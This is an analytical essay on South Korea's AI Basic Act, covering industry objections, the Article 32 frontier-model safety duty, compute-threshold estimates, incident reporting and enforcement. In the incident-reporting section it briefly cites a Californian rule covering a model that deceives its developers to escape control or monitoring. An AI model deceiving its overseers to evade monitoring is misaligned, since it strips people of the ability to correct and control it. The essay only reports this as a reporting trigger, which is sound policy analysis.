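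Defenders can also argue that an independent body would know too little. In a column arguing for AI self-regulation, the lawyer Lee Sang-jik (2026) writes that government lacks the private sector's expertise and can't keep up with the technology. A new agency would presumably start even further behind. Chang herself grants that MSIT deals well with security threats and technical safety, and mainly wants the human rights commission involved in assessing effects on rights. This concession matters because catastrophic misuse is largely a technical problem.

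But the existing arrangement is also short of people. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026) reported from a parliamentary audit that the National Information Society Agency, a public body, has eight employees handling high-impact AI, all of whom have other duties. A government could also leave the testers where they are and give another body the power to see their results and stop a launch. This would need far fewer specialists than a second testing institute.

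The best reply for now is that MSIT has little to restrain. If no Korean model is dangerous enough to delay, the ministry has never faced the choice in the example, and its leniency has so far added little catastrophic risk. But firms form their expectations before they reach the frontier. In August 2026, ten lawmakers proposed letting the state designate and manage high-risk models, according to Ahn Se-jun's survey of amendment bills (2026). If MSIT received that power, the firms it might one day restrain would already have seen for years how it treats them.

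### What the record can settle

Some of this dispute is about facts that can be checked in the documents. Comparing the written comments on the decree with the final text would show how many requests MSIT accepted from industry and how many from civil society, which would be better evidence than the number of consultation meetings. Stigler's theory predicts that a captured ministry will be stricter with foreign developers than with its own champions, and a few years of enforcement would show whether MSIT is.

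A research group set up by Korea's broadcasting and media regulator has proposed an AI user protection law with fines linked to revenue and criminal penalties for some serious violations, as Seo Hyo-bin reported in November 2026. The sceptics would expect this from a body that has less of an AI industry to promote, though regulators also like to expand their powers. The government wants other ministries to build their AI legislation around the Korean AI Basic Act, according to Cho Byeo-ri's report on the strategy committee (2026). If the revenue-linked fines are dropped in that process, the sceptics will have a stronger case.

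A lack of delayed launches would prove little, because firms might have ignored the ministry's threat, or believed it and done the safety work. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing what firms spent on safety and whether a bad test result ever changed their plans. The ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries by September 2026, 212 of them about transparency duties, according to Cho's report on gaps in the law (2026). Companies evidently take some of the law seriously despite the grace period, but labelling AI output is much cheaper than postponing a flagship model.

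No record can show how large the expected harm is. Someone who estimates it at 2 instead of 15 will think the ministry is right to allow the release, because a delay would prevent a harm of 2 but cost the firm alone 8.

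## The view that binding rules come too early for countries still catching up

Civil society groups find MSIT too lenient, but much of Korean industry thinks it already asks too much. Start-up associations, big-business lobbies and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argue that Korea is regulating an industry it is still building. They make a fairly good case against the rules on labelling and high-impact AI, but a much weaker one against the safety duty on frontier models. People often treat the two arguments as one, partly because the same few articles of the Korean AI Basic Act contain all of these rules.

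| Rule | What companies must do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling (Article 31) | Tell users when a product runs on AI, and mark AI-generated content | Nobody knows how much AI editing counts, and labels are easy to remove |
| High-performance AI (Article 32) | Manage the risks of systems trained with very large amounts of computing, and report to MSIT | Computing is a poor measure of danger |
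| High-impact AI (Articles 33–35) | Check whether a product is in a sensitive category and, if so, manage its risks, explain its results and keep human oversight | The category is vague, and the paperwork weighs most on small firms |

### Vague definitions and paperwork

The fullest critique is ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, written after MSIT published its draft decree in September 2025. The paper names no funder, but ITIF's donors include technology companies. ITIF likes the law's national strategy and most of its industrial policy, but objects mainly to the regulation. It complains that the law's definition of an AI system covers almost anything that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions with some autonomy, which could include a statistical model in a spreadsheet. ITIF would limit the term to machine-learning systems whose parameters the provider or user doesn't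 know.

This matters less than it seems, because the definition is only the first test. No spreadsheet uses enough computing power to fall under Article 32, and one counts as high-impact only if it could seriously affect someone's life, safety or basic rights. A simple formula that rejects job applicants might qualify, but applicants have the same reason to want an explanation whether or not it uses machine learning.

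The vagueness of "high-impact" is a bigger problem. MSIT released its guidelines the day before the law took effect. In Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?*, a start-up's only policy employee describes having to get through 420 pages of rules and guidance. An expert at Startup Alliance, which lobbies for start-ups, adds that some firms now treat their products as high-impact from the outset, just in case. These are anecdotes from people who want lighter rules, but the government has largely conceded the point. In September 2026 it was rewriting the high-impact guidelines, aiming to finish in January 2027 or by mid-2027 at the latest, according to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun. The period without fines is also due to end that January, so MSIT could start fining companies before they have the final criteria.

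ITIF also argues that firms will fill in risk reports without making anything safer, and that each ministry should set measurable standards and test products against them. The proposal is attractive, but someone would first have to write the tests, and a small firm might find a demanding accuracy test more expensive than a report. MSIT has tried to reduce the paperwork more directly. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reports that the draft decree recognised work firms had already done to meet similar duties under other laws.

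The critics want different changes. Startup Alliance wants rules "proportional to company size and actual risk", as its co-chairman put it in Money Today's *From AI to entrepreneurial second chances* (2026). ITIF wants the law to stop giving small firms priority for government support, because it thinks large firms are the ones that can compete abroad. It also wants to delete the law's list of research priorities, which includes safety and privacy, so that MSIT could set them more flexibly. Deleting the list seems unlikely to ease regulation, since funding safety research places no duty on any company.

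### What the start-up surveys measured

The most quoted evidence is a survey of 101 AI start-ups that Startup Alliance published on 3 December 2025. Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"* reports that only two firms, or 2 percent, had a compliance plan and were preparing. Another 48.5 percent didn't know the details of the law and weren't prepared, and the same share knew about the law but hadn't prepared enough.

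The sample was only 101 firms, but the share with a plan was so low that, if those firms were typical, the true share would be unlikely to exceed about 7 percent. The reason so few had a plan is less clear. MSIT had not finished the decree, so some firms may have sensibly waited for the final text, and others may have had few duties to prepare for. The figure describes firms before the law took effect, so it was out of date when Kim Si-so's report on the employers' request for more time (2026) repeated it in December 2026.

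Readiness is low outside Korea too. The Dutch Chamber of Commerce found that only 2 to 3 percent of firms were actively preparing for the European Union's AI law, and that half did not know about it (KVK's *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act*). Those were businesses in general, most of which presumably don't sell AI, so the Korean result is still more worrying.

Startup Alliance also asked which provisions would restrict companies most. Safety and reliability certification came first with 27.7 percent, followed by dataset transparency (23.8), the designation of high-risk AI (17.8) and labelling (15.8). The frontier duty was not among these four. The top answer is odd, because ITIF describes the certification scheme as voluntary. Perhaps firms expect customers to insist on certificates. But nearly half of the firms didn't know what was in the law, so the ranking may partly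 reflect their fears about it.

An earlier Startup Alliance survey, also of 101 AI start-ups and possibly the same ones, found that they wanted other kinds of government help at least as much as regulatory reform. It ran online from 10 to 19 September 2025, through a business networking service, and included firms at every funding stage, according to Lee Ji-young's report for the association (2025). When asked which government AI policy they had the highest hopes for, 20.8 percent of firms chose regulatory reform, just behind the 22.8 percent that chose computing and other infrastructure. When firms could name three policies, regulatory reform fell to fourth, with 48.5 percent, behind investment and finance (62.4 percent), support for research and trials, and access to data.

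Neither survey shows whether Korea has lost any products or investment because of the law. European surveys come closer to measuring such losses. A third of developers at small European tech companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, according to Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, while 60 percent had made no such changes. The App Association's *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs* uses an online poll of more than 1,000 small firms to draw a similar contrast with America. The association lobbies for app developers, and the firms were judging their own losses. Still, a third is a lot, and it would be surprising if Korean rules had no such effect. Some of the removed features may have deserved removal, but a survey of developers can't show whether they did.

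### The attempts to postpone the law

The campaign to delay the law began almost as soon as parliament passed it. In March 2025, 65 experts formed a committee to study amendments (Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*). In April, Hwang Jung-a of the Democratic Party, then the largest party in parliament, proposed delaying Articles 31 to 35 by three years, to January 2029. She feared that regulating too early would make Korea miss its chance to become an AI power (MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025)).

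That range includes Article 32, so a company training the largest model in the country would have got the same three years as a start-up that makes webtoons. None of Hwang's stated reasons was specific to frontier models.

The bill stalled, and Hwang told Yoo (2025), in *AI law revision may not proceed quickly*, that parliament was unlikely to review it soon because the new government had not settled its AI policy. By October she was asking only that start-ups and venture firms be spared investigations and fines for three years, and cited ITIF in support. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that he was considering more than a year without fines (Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*), and in November MSIT promised at least one year. The law's duties still began on time, with only enforcement delayed. Parliament's first amendment to the law did not change this.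 MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* describes it as mostly a legal basis for newer government programmes.

Larger firms have since joined in. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries requested 19 changes and objected that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI sold to customers (Park Dong-hae, 2026). In December the Korea Enterprises Federation asked the government to extend the grace period. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Seungmin Helen Lee, 2026) instead recommends a phased timetable with higher fines. The Korea Foundation, a Korean public body rather than a firm facing the fines, sponsored the paper.

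Several bills from the summer of 2026 address the start-ups' complaints more precisely than a general delay would. At a parliamentary round table in January 2026, the head of the start-up KODIT asked how anyone could tell a partly edited image from a fully generated one, and why a developer should be held responsible for users who remove watermarks (Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act*). One of the bills that Ahn describes would exempt simple edits such as colour correction. Another would have developers add machine-readable marks and leave visible labels to the companies that run the service. Neither proposal requires changing the frontier duty.

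### Whether computing measures danger

ITIF's objection to Article 32 applies to any law that identifies frontier models by the computing used to train them. The Korean threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, a count of the arithmetic steps used in training. ITIF, citing the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani, argues that this count does not reliably predict what a model can do, let alone how people will use it. Different kinds of AI need very different amounts of computing, so a threshold that suits language models could miss a powerful vision model. A developer can also make a finished model much more capable with a little extra training. And as chips and algorithms improve, the same number of steps produces a more capable model each year.

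These points are all correct, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has made the last one hard to ignore. Jeon Soo-bong's 2025 report for the Center for Free Enterprise, a Korean free-market institute, presents DeepSeek's strong, cheap model as a reason for Korea to worry about competition, but the model is also a reason to worry about computing thresholds.

But the threshold only determines which models get a closer look, and missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one. When it catches a harmless model, a company that could afford an enormous training run has to do an unnecessary risk assessment. Nobody has to assess a dangerous model that it misses. ITIF's examples are mostly of models the threshold would miss, so they support adding another trigger, such as poor results on a test for biological misuse, more than they support dropping the threshold.

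ITIF would replace the threshold with tests after release, in which Korea's AI Safety Institute would examine deployed models in high-impact sectors and track failures. This suits a hospital tool that turns out to misjudge certain patients, but not a model that helps someone make a pathogen. The first recorded failure of such a model could be the catastrophe, and a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Such models have to be tested before release, but testing every model would burden small firms far more than the present rule does. Developers know roughly how much computing a model will use before they train it, so computing is a practical way to decide which models to test first.

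Startup Alliance makes a more modest request. It wants MSIT to set the computing standard for each AI model. The law refers to AI systems and covers companies that develop or provide them, so a start-up selling a service built on a huge American model might reasonably be unsure whether the duty applies to it. MSIT can clarify this without weakening the rule for whoever trained the model.

### Whether a follower should wait

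Even a well-designed threshold might be pointless if the dangerous models are developed outside Korea. An American developer can keep its product out of Korea and continue training at home, but Korean firms can't easily leave. On this view, the threshold would slow Korean firms without making the world safer.

American companies have a related complaint that rules differ from country to country. Amazon's cloud business praised Korea for putting guidance before punishment in the law's first year but warned that such differences discourage investment, according to Shim Jae-min's report (2026). Amazon sells the same services in many countries, so it has an interest in a single standard. US trade officials have been milder, and the International Trade Administration only tells exporters to prepare for the law.

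ITIF thinks the law is too hard on foreign companies because Article 36 makes larger foreign providers appoint a representative in Korea. This criticism is in tension with the worry that the rules will affect only Korean firms. MSIT can already deliver orders to Korean companies, and the representative lets it deliver them to foreign ones too.

The leading firms also face rules outside Korea. In August 2026 the European Union gained powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, and Korean industry expected little extra burden because it already had a law at home (Lee Na-yeon and Nam Hyuk-woo's report on EU enforcement, 2026). A firm that plans to sell in Europe would therefore gain little if Korea delayed its own rules. However, Korea's frontier duty does almost nothing for world safety while no Korean model is near the frontier and the duty doesn't cover foreign models.

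It is unclear how long that will last. Asia Economy reported that in 2025 MSIT cited a survey putting Korean AI technology 1.3 years behind the United States and Japan's 1.5 years behind. Hwang's bill would have delayed the frontier duty by more than twice the Korean gap. The gap may never close, since the Americans are moving too, and an average for AI technology is a poor guide to the best single model. But Motif has already shown that a tiny firm can get far with little computing power. Korea took 13 months to apply its law after passing it, and a start-up could go from one funding round to the next in that time. Rules written only after a dangerous Korean model appears would probably come too late.

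Defenders of the law reassure start-ups that the frontier duty exempts small models by design, but they also argue that a small firm could catch up quickly and cheaply. If the second claim is right, the exemption could cover a dangerous model. Fixing that would require a lower threshold or a trigger based on test results, and either could bring start-ups under the duty. The complaint about small firms' costs would then apply to frontier safety as well, and the government might have to pay for the tests.

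Another argument is that rules cost less when firms can build them in from the start. This is plausible for safety testing, because a developer can plan tests and keep records during training more easily than it can reconstruct them later. But an AI developer quoted by the Korea Enterprises Federation fairly objects that a firm that builds its systems around provisional standards may have to rebuild them when the standards change. Early rules save money only if they stay fairly stable. The labelling and high-impact criteria have changed, but a developer would probably need to test for cyber and biological misuse under any later version of the frontier duty.

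When the grace period ends, MSIT could act on this difference by delaying fines under the labelling and high-impact rules until some months after it publishes final criteria, while enforcing the frontier duty from January 2027 as planned. None of the four provisions that start-ups ranked as most restrictive would prevent this.

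## What Korea's safety duty requires, whom it covers and how it is enforced

Article 32, the part of the Korean AI Basic Act written for frontier models, has had little visible effect since January 2026. Korean models appear to be well below its computing threshold, and officials initially believed that no foreign model met all its conditions either. A developer that defies MSIT risks a fine of about $20,000.

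### How the law was put together

Parliament merged 19 bills into the law on 26 December 2024. Ruling-party lawmakers had sponsored five, opposition lawmakers twelve, and lawmakers from both sides the other two, according to Shin & Kim's note on the law's passage (2024). Both promotion and regulation had cross-party support, which may help explain why the law survived a change of government. When it took effect on 22 January 2026, Korea became the second jurisdiction, after the European Union, with a general AI law.

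*A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, by the lawyer Andrew Eichen, notes that the act parliament passed gives little detail about how far each duty extends or which company in a supply chain owes it. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, by the law firm Baker Botts, describes how MSIT supplies that detail through a presidential decree, ministerial notices and guidelines. The decree sets numbers such as the computing threshold. The notices specify what a company has to document and when to file it, and the non-binding guidelines add examples and forms. MSIT released drafts of all three in September 2025 and took formal comments on the decree from 12 November to 22 December, as Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* reported.

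The decree was ready when the law took effect, but the notice for Article 32, which gives detailed instructions for fulfilling the safety duty, was not. Companies were still commenting on a draft in late August 2026, so the duty had been binding for at least seven months without final instructions.

Besides the labelling rules and Article 32, the law has a third set of rules, for high-impact AI, which depend on what people use a system for. CSET's translation lists ten fields, including drinking water, nuclear facilities, police use of biometric data, loan decisions and the assessment of schoolchildren. These rules suit software installed in a waterworks, but they are poorly suited to a general chatbot that might explain how to poison the water, because nobody is using that chatbot to run a water supply. MSIT can add fields by decree, but they would still be defined by use, so catastrophic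 misuse falls mostly under Article 32.

### What a developer has to do

A company training a model covered by Article 32 must identify risks at every stage of the model's life, then assess and reduce them. The August 2026 draft notice defines risk by how likely an AI system is to harm someone's life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and by how severe the harm could be. By that definition, the assessment should include both frequent but minor harms, such as slightly unfair credit scores, and unlikely but severe ones, such as helping someone make a pathogen.

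The company must also set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. According to Baker Botts' account of the 2025 drafts, this means watching the AI system in real time, grading how serious a problem is, stopping or reversing a bad release, telling users, and investigating afterwards. The draft guidelines also covered red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

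Finally, the company submits its results to the minister of science. The 2025 draft notice would have given it three months to do so after "confirmation", presumably that the duty applied. After that, it would have had to file once a year, and within a month of any material change or new risk.

None of these steps requires a company to get MSIT's permission before releasing a model. With a three-month deadline, the public could be using the model before the ministry read the results. A company that took the assessment seriously would still find problems before launch, and a written record would be awkward for a company that launched despite a known danger. But the company assesses its own model, and the results go to a ministry that may want the model to succeed.

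Some American states rely more on public disclosure. California and New York require large developers to publish their safety policies, and California also protects employees who reveal risks, according to Kim Dong-won's 2026 survey of frontier AI rules for the news site ZDNet Korea. The Korean act's article headings don't mention whistleblowers in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation. Other Korean laws may protect them, but because the ministry depends on companies' own reports, it would benefit from more clearly encouraging insiders to come forward.

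### Reporting an accident

The August draft is strictest about accidents. It sets three deadlines, according to comments to MSIT from the Business Software Alliance, or BSA (2026), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. A company must report an incident within 24 hours of learning about it. Within seven days of that report it must explain its first response, and within 15 days it must give the cause, the damage, what it has done about any remaining danger and how it will prevent a repeat. The 2025 draft had allowed seven days after a serious incident, so MSIT tightened this rule between drafts. That is slight evidence that the ministry does not always give way to industry.

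| Rule | First report due |
|---|---|
| Korea (draft notice, August 2026) | 24 hours after the company learns of the incident |
| New York (law due to take effect in 2027) | 72 hours |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| European Union (high-risk systems) | 15 days, 10 if someone may have died, 2 for widespread violations or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

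BSA wants more time for the first report and no fixed deadline for the last. It has a point about the last one, since 15 days is short for finding out why a large model did something nobody expected. The European figures it cites support its case less well, because they apply to AI in sensitive uses and not to frontier models as such. A first report also doesn't need to explain much. If a model has helped someone attack a hospital network, other hospitals would benefit from a short warning that day, even if it was partly wrong.

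The objection to the definitions is stronger. The draft defines an incident as a failure of the AI, or something similar, that causes a risk to materialise or seriously harms public safety. Korea's constitution protects a long list of fundamental rights, including reputation and property, so BSA fears that companies will have to report ordinary wrong answers. It also warns that companies might identify fewer risks to protect themselves. That would defeat the purpose of Article 32, because the other steps it requires start from the list of risks.

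BSA proposes limiting reports to concrete harm such as death, serious injury or major property damage. This would solve the problem with trivial errors but also exclude near misses. A Californian rule that BSA itself quotes in a footnote would cover some of them. It requires developers to report a model that deceives them to escape their control or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

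The Korean draft may also not cover misuse. A model that gives a terrorist accurate instructions has not failed in the usual sense, because it has answered the question. Whether the definition covers this case depends on the words "or something similar", and MSIT could settle this by adding deliberate misuse to the definition.

### Three tests that a system must meet

Article 32 covers a system only if it was trained using at least 10²⁶ FLOP, uses state-of-the-art AI technology, and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

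The European Union also starts with a computing threshold, which it sets at 10²⁵ operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and the developer bears the burden of proving otherwise. Developers of these models have had safety duties since August 2025. A Korean guide to the EU's code of practice (2026), published by Korea's AI Safety Institute, explains that the code is voluntary but that a developer who ignores it may find it harder to prove compliance. Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model above it is covered only if it also meets the other two tests.

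A company can count the computing it uses, but the state-of-the-art test is vaguer. Under that test, a model can also drop out of Article 32 because its rivals improve, even though a model that could help make a pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2028. The availability of better models makes the old one less of an added danger only if they refuse such requests no more reliably than it does.

The risk test seems close to circular, because a developer has to assess a model's risks if the model is risky but would normally learn how risky it is from the assessment. The result also depends on whether officials judge the model with or without its safeguards. A chatbot that refuses nearly all questions about pathogens might pose little risk as sold but a lot once someone removes the refusals. If developers can count their safeguards when deciding whether the duty applies, the firms whose safeguards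 most need outside scrutiny could conclude that they are exempt.

Baker Botts' summary of the 2025 drafts refers to systems above the threshold "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". The power to designate systems would have let MSIT regulate a dangerous model that needed little computing. The version in force omits this power, but an August 2026 bill would let the state designate high-risk models, which would presumably restore a similar power.

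The word "system" also causes the uncertainty that start-ups have complained about, since one model may be combined with different software in hundreds of systems. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* calls the AI system the main thing the law regulates, but BSA wants MSIT to state that Article 32 applies to models. BSA's position seems right, because the threshold is based on training and only models are trained. A single assessment of the underlying model would also be more useful than hundreds of assessments by companies that built translation apps with it. Some risks appear only in the finished system, such as when a company gives a model access to bank accounts, but a rule for models could leave those risks to whoever granted the access.

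The August draft also covers companies that modify someone else's model. If a "substantial modification" brings a system above the threshold, the company that made the change must meet the entire safety duty. BSA objects that this company can't see the original training data or test results, while the original developer has no safety duty because its model was below the threshold.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another company adds 0.6 × 10²⁵ through further training. The total of 1.01 × 10²⁶ is over the threshold, so the second company is responsible for risks that mostly come from the first company's work. This is unfair, but the extra training alone would take about three times as much computing as one of Korea's largest models probably needed. A hospital that adapts a chatbot to its own records will use a tiny fraction of that. The problem would mainly affect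 a few rich companies, and MSIT could solve it by making each company responsible for what it controls, as BSA proposes.

### How far Korean models are from the threshold

For most language models, a short formula gives a decent estimate of the computing used in training:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts during training, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more operations per parameter to work out the adjustments. Only active parameters count because many recent models use just a small part of the network for each token.

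SK Telecom's entry in the national model contest, A.X K1, is a model of this kind. SK Telecom (2025) described it as Korea's first with more than 500 billion parameters. It has 519 billion in total, but only 33 billion are active at a time. The announcement gives no number of tokens, so assume 10 trillion:

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is one-fiftieth of the Korean threshold and one-fifth of the European one. A.X K1 would reach the Korean threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP only after training on about 500 trillion tokens, 50 times the number guessed here. Even if all 519 billion parameters had been active, training on 10 trillion tokens would have taken about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of the Korean threshold.

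One can also start from the chips. Nvidia's B200, an advanced AI processor, does about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training. Big training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of the maximum because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose a team has 1,000 B200s for six months, or about 15.8 million seconds:

1,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 15.8 million ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

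That's about one-seventh of the threshold. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast on these chips, the team could reach roughly two-sevenths.

A third estimate is based on cost. Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing for Motif's latest model cost about $15 million. At an assumed $3 per B200 hour and the same 40 percent utilization, that buys about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is the roughest of the three estimates, because Motif may have paid a different price or used other chips, but it suggests that the best open model from outside China needed only about a sixth of the computing threshold in Article 32.

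| Training run | Approximate FLOP | Share of Korean threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K1, assuming 10 trillion tokens | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1/50 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 1/10 |
| 1,000 B200 chips for six months | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1/7 |
| $15 million of computing at $3 per chip-hour | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1/6 |
| Korean threshold | 10²⁶ | 1 |

On these figures, the difference between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ matters a lot for Korea. Its strongest developers are probably working in that range or just below it, so the EU would presume that some of their models pose systemic risk, while Korea's frontier duty wouldn't cover them. Min thinks MSIT's threshold ensures that very few models will ever qualify, though "ever" is too strong. California's law also uses 10²⁶, so the number isn't unusual, but California's largest developers have clearly reached that scale and Korea's haven't.

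Korea could reach the threshold fairly soon. The calculation above implies that 7,000 B200s could do it in six months. In November 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, expected Nvidia to deliver 260,000 processors to Korea as planned, according to ZDNet Korea. Those chips will go to many users, but one project would need under 3 percent of them. At $3 per chip per hour, the run would cost a little over $90 million. That is more than an even share of the national contest's budget, though a group the size of SK could pay for it without help.

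Coverage will also depend on how officials count computing. The 2025 guidelines let developers choose among theoretical estimates, statistical methods and hardware logs. The August draft counts all computing related to training, including data preparation and later fine-tuning, but lets a developer leave out work that did not substantially contribute to performance. BSA complains that the draft doesn't define "substantially", so companies can't tell when they're covered. This should worry safety advocates too, because a developer slightly above the threshold has a reason to decide that some failed experiments contributed nothing.

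A computing threshold is also hard to apply when a large model is used to train a smaller one. SK Telecom calls A.X K1 a "teacher model" and plans to transfer its knowledge to models with fewer than 70 billion parameters. A smaller model trained this way can gain much of the larger one's ability with far less computing. If officials count only the smaller model's own training, a future Korean model could learn from one above the threshold and stay far below it. If they also count the computing used to train the larger model, the duty would cover many harmless models. Testing what the smaller model can do would work better than either method.

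### Whether Article 32 covers anyone yet

The officials' view in January that Article 32 covered nobody is plausible for Korean models. It was already surprising for foreign ones, because outside estimates had put several American models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, although developers rarely publish the figure. Officials may have lacked the figures or thought that the models did not meet the risk criterion.

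By late 2026 the second explanation had become hard to defend. The US government had temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5, so the model would seem to use state-of-the-art technology and pose a serious risk. Yet Kim Dong-won's November survey, which explains the three tests to companies, names no system that meets them. BSA's comments name none either, although its members include companies that would expect to be among the first affected.

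MSIT may have reached a conclusion in private. If it hasn't, a practical problem is that the developer holds the training figures. MSIT can normally investigate a company it suspects of breaking the rules, but it has suspended nearly all such investigations until at least January 2027, so for now it mostly relies on developers to come forward.

MSIT could resolve this most simply by publishing a list of covered systems, with its reasons. Companies would then know whether their systems are covered, and outsiders could see whether MSIT treats Korean and American models with similar capabilities the same way. The list would not need to reveal exact training figures, only that a model is above the threshold.

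### From an order to a fine

MSIT can fine a company directly for not telling users that a chatbot runs on AI. If the company doesn't check whether the chatbot could help someone make a pathogen, MSIT must first order it to correct the failure, and can fine it only if it doesn't comply. Bad risk management is not among the grounds that the law firm Cooley lists for a fine of up to 30 million won, which are failing to notify users, failing to appoint a required representative in Korea, disobeying a corrective order and refusing an inspection.

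| Violation | First step | Fine of up to 30 million won |
|---|---|---|
| Not telling users that a product runs on AI | Fine | Immediately |
| Not labelling AI-generated content | Corrective order | If the company ignores the order |
| Not managing frontier risks (Article 32) | Corrective order | If the company ignores the order |
| Not managing high-impact risks | Corrective order | If the company ignores the order |
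| Not appointing a required representative | Fine | Immediately |

Starting with an order is a reasonable way to supervise frontier AI. Officials and developers will often disagree in good faith about whether a safeguard is good enough, and an order can get the safeguard fixed rather than only punish the company for lacking it. But the fine for disobeying the order is too small to make companies comply. A foreign company with worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won, one of the thresholds at which it needs a Korean representative, would lose 0.003 percent of that revenue.

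MSIT's power comes mainly from the orders themselves, which Cooley reports can include suspending a service that threatens safety. A company that earns 10 billion won a year from AI services in Korea would lose about 27 million won in sales for each day of suspension, nearly as much as the maximum fine. After a month, it would have lost more than 25 times the maximum fine. A credible threat of suspension could therefore change a big developer's behavior even though the fine can't.

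Suspension orders have two weaknesses. First, the penalty under the act for ignoring one would be another 30 million won fine. A large Korean firm would probably comply anyway because it needs the government's goodwill in many other matters, but a foreign firm might be less worried. Second, if a model is released openly, as SK Telecom planned for A.X K1, an order can't withdraw the copies that companies have already downloaded.

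The grace period on fines also covers investigations and corrective orders, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). Until it ends, MSIT will investigate only in very exceptional cases, such as a loss of life or a human rights violation that causes serious public concern.

For a hiring tool, this is a reasonable compromise. If the tool rejects every applicant over fifty, MSIT can step in after the complaints start, and the applicants can still get jobs. For frontier AI, the exception comes too late because the first failure may be catastrophic. MSIT could have kept its power to inspect frontier developers while leaving start-ups alone. There are so few frontier developers that this would hardly have reduced the relief for everyone else.

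### Foreign developers and the military

The law applies to AI made abroad if it affects users or the market in Korea. According to Shin & Kim, a foreign company without an address in Korea must appoint a local representative under Article 36 if, in the previous year, its total revenue was at least 1 trillion won, its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won, or its AI averaged more than a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year. A company below these thresholds also needs a representative if MSIT has fined it for ignoring a corrective order. The representative's duties include submitting the safety results that Article 32 requires.

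These conditions should catch the big American services. They could miss a laboratory that publishes its models for free, because it may earn almost nothing in Korea and not know how many people there run its models on their own machines. Its models might still be as capable as those of a company with a million daily users. For such a developer, the amount of computing used in training would be a better trigger for Article 36 than revenue, though a foreign laboratory with no assets in Korea might ignore a letter from MSIT.

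DLA Piper counts national institutions as developers under the act, so a state laboratory that trained a covered model would also have to report to MSIT. The act does not apply, however, to defence or national security. Most countries would want some secrecy for military AI, but the exclusion means that Article 32 requires no assessment of systems that may cause severe harm by design. Developers could also avoid the duty by moving work from a civilian to a military project. A company that also sold the same model to the public should still owe the duty for the civilian version, and MSIT could make that explicit.

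### What changed in July 2026

Parliament amended the act on 30 December 2025, before it took effect. Some of the changes, including those to the National AI Strategy Committee, applied from 22 January 2026, and the others from 21 July. Shin & Kim's note on the accompanying draft decree covers five topics, none of which is a new safety duty.

Besides the priority for AI products in public purchasing, the government gained a legal basis to help people pay for AI services, including students, scientists and groups with poor access to AI. Ministries could request that a state-backed venture fund invest in AI start-ups. Universities and companies could set up AI research institutes with MSIT's permission and receive money, equipment and administrative help from the state.

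The amendment added three articles to the chapter on developing the industry, which now has 17, and none to the chapter on ethics and trust, which still has ten. Article counts are a crude measure of a law's priorities, since one strict article could matter more than ten vague ones, but Article 32 didn't become any stricter. A safety condition would have been a natural addition for institutes that use the new support to train large models, but the draft decree's requirements for these institutes concern their facilities, staff and finances.

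Meanwhile, MSIT had begun to review the law's regulatory half. In March 2026 it set up a working group of academics, industry associations and civil society organisations to find parts that need improvement. BSA, which belongs to the group, expects it to consider whether computing is still the right measure, whether the safety duty should apply to models, and who should bear it. BSA therefore asked MSIT to postpone the Article 32 notice until the review ends.

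BSA shares the employers' worry about building systems around provisional rules, and it could well be right about the forms and deadlines. But the review could take a long time, and until MSIT issues a notice, companies can say that nobody has told them how to comply. MSIT could issue the notice now for the few developers above the threshold and revise it later. These developers have large legal departments, and most already prepare similar documents for Europe or California.

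### The November framework

On 6 November 2026 the strategy committee adopted principles for ministries to follow when they write AI laws, in response to a sharp rise in the number of bills. In about 29 months, lawmakers had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's whole four-year term (Kim Dong-won, 2026). Under the new framework, the government will first try to amend the Korean AI Basic Act or other existing laws, and will write a separate law only where that won't work. For companies, it will concentrate on clarifying existing duties rather than adding new ones.

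MSIT could make Article 32 much clearer without creating a new obligation by defining "substantial modification", explaining how to judge the risk test and deciding whether the duty applies to models. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would be harder. The government could do it without asking parliament, because the number is in the decree, but the companies newly covered by Article 32 would see it as a new duty. The framework therefore gives MSIT a reason to refuse to lower the threshold.

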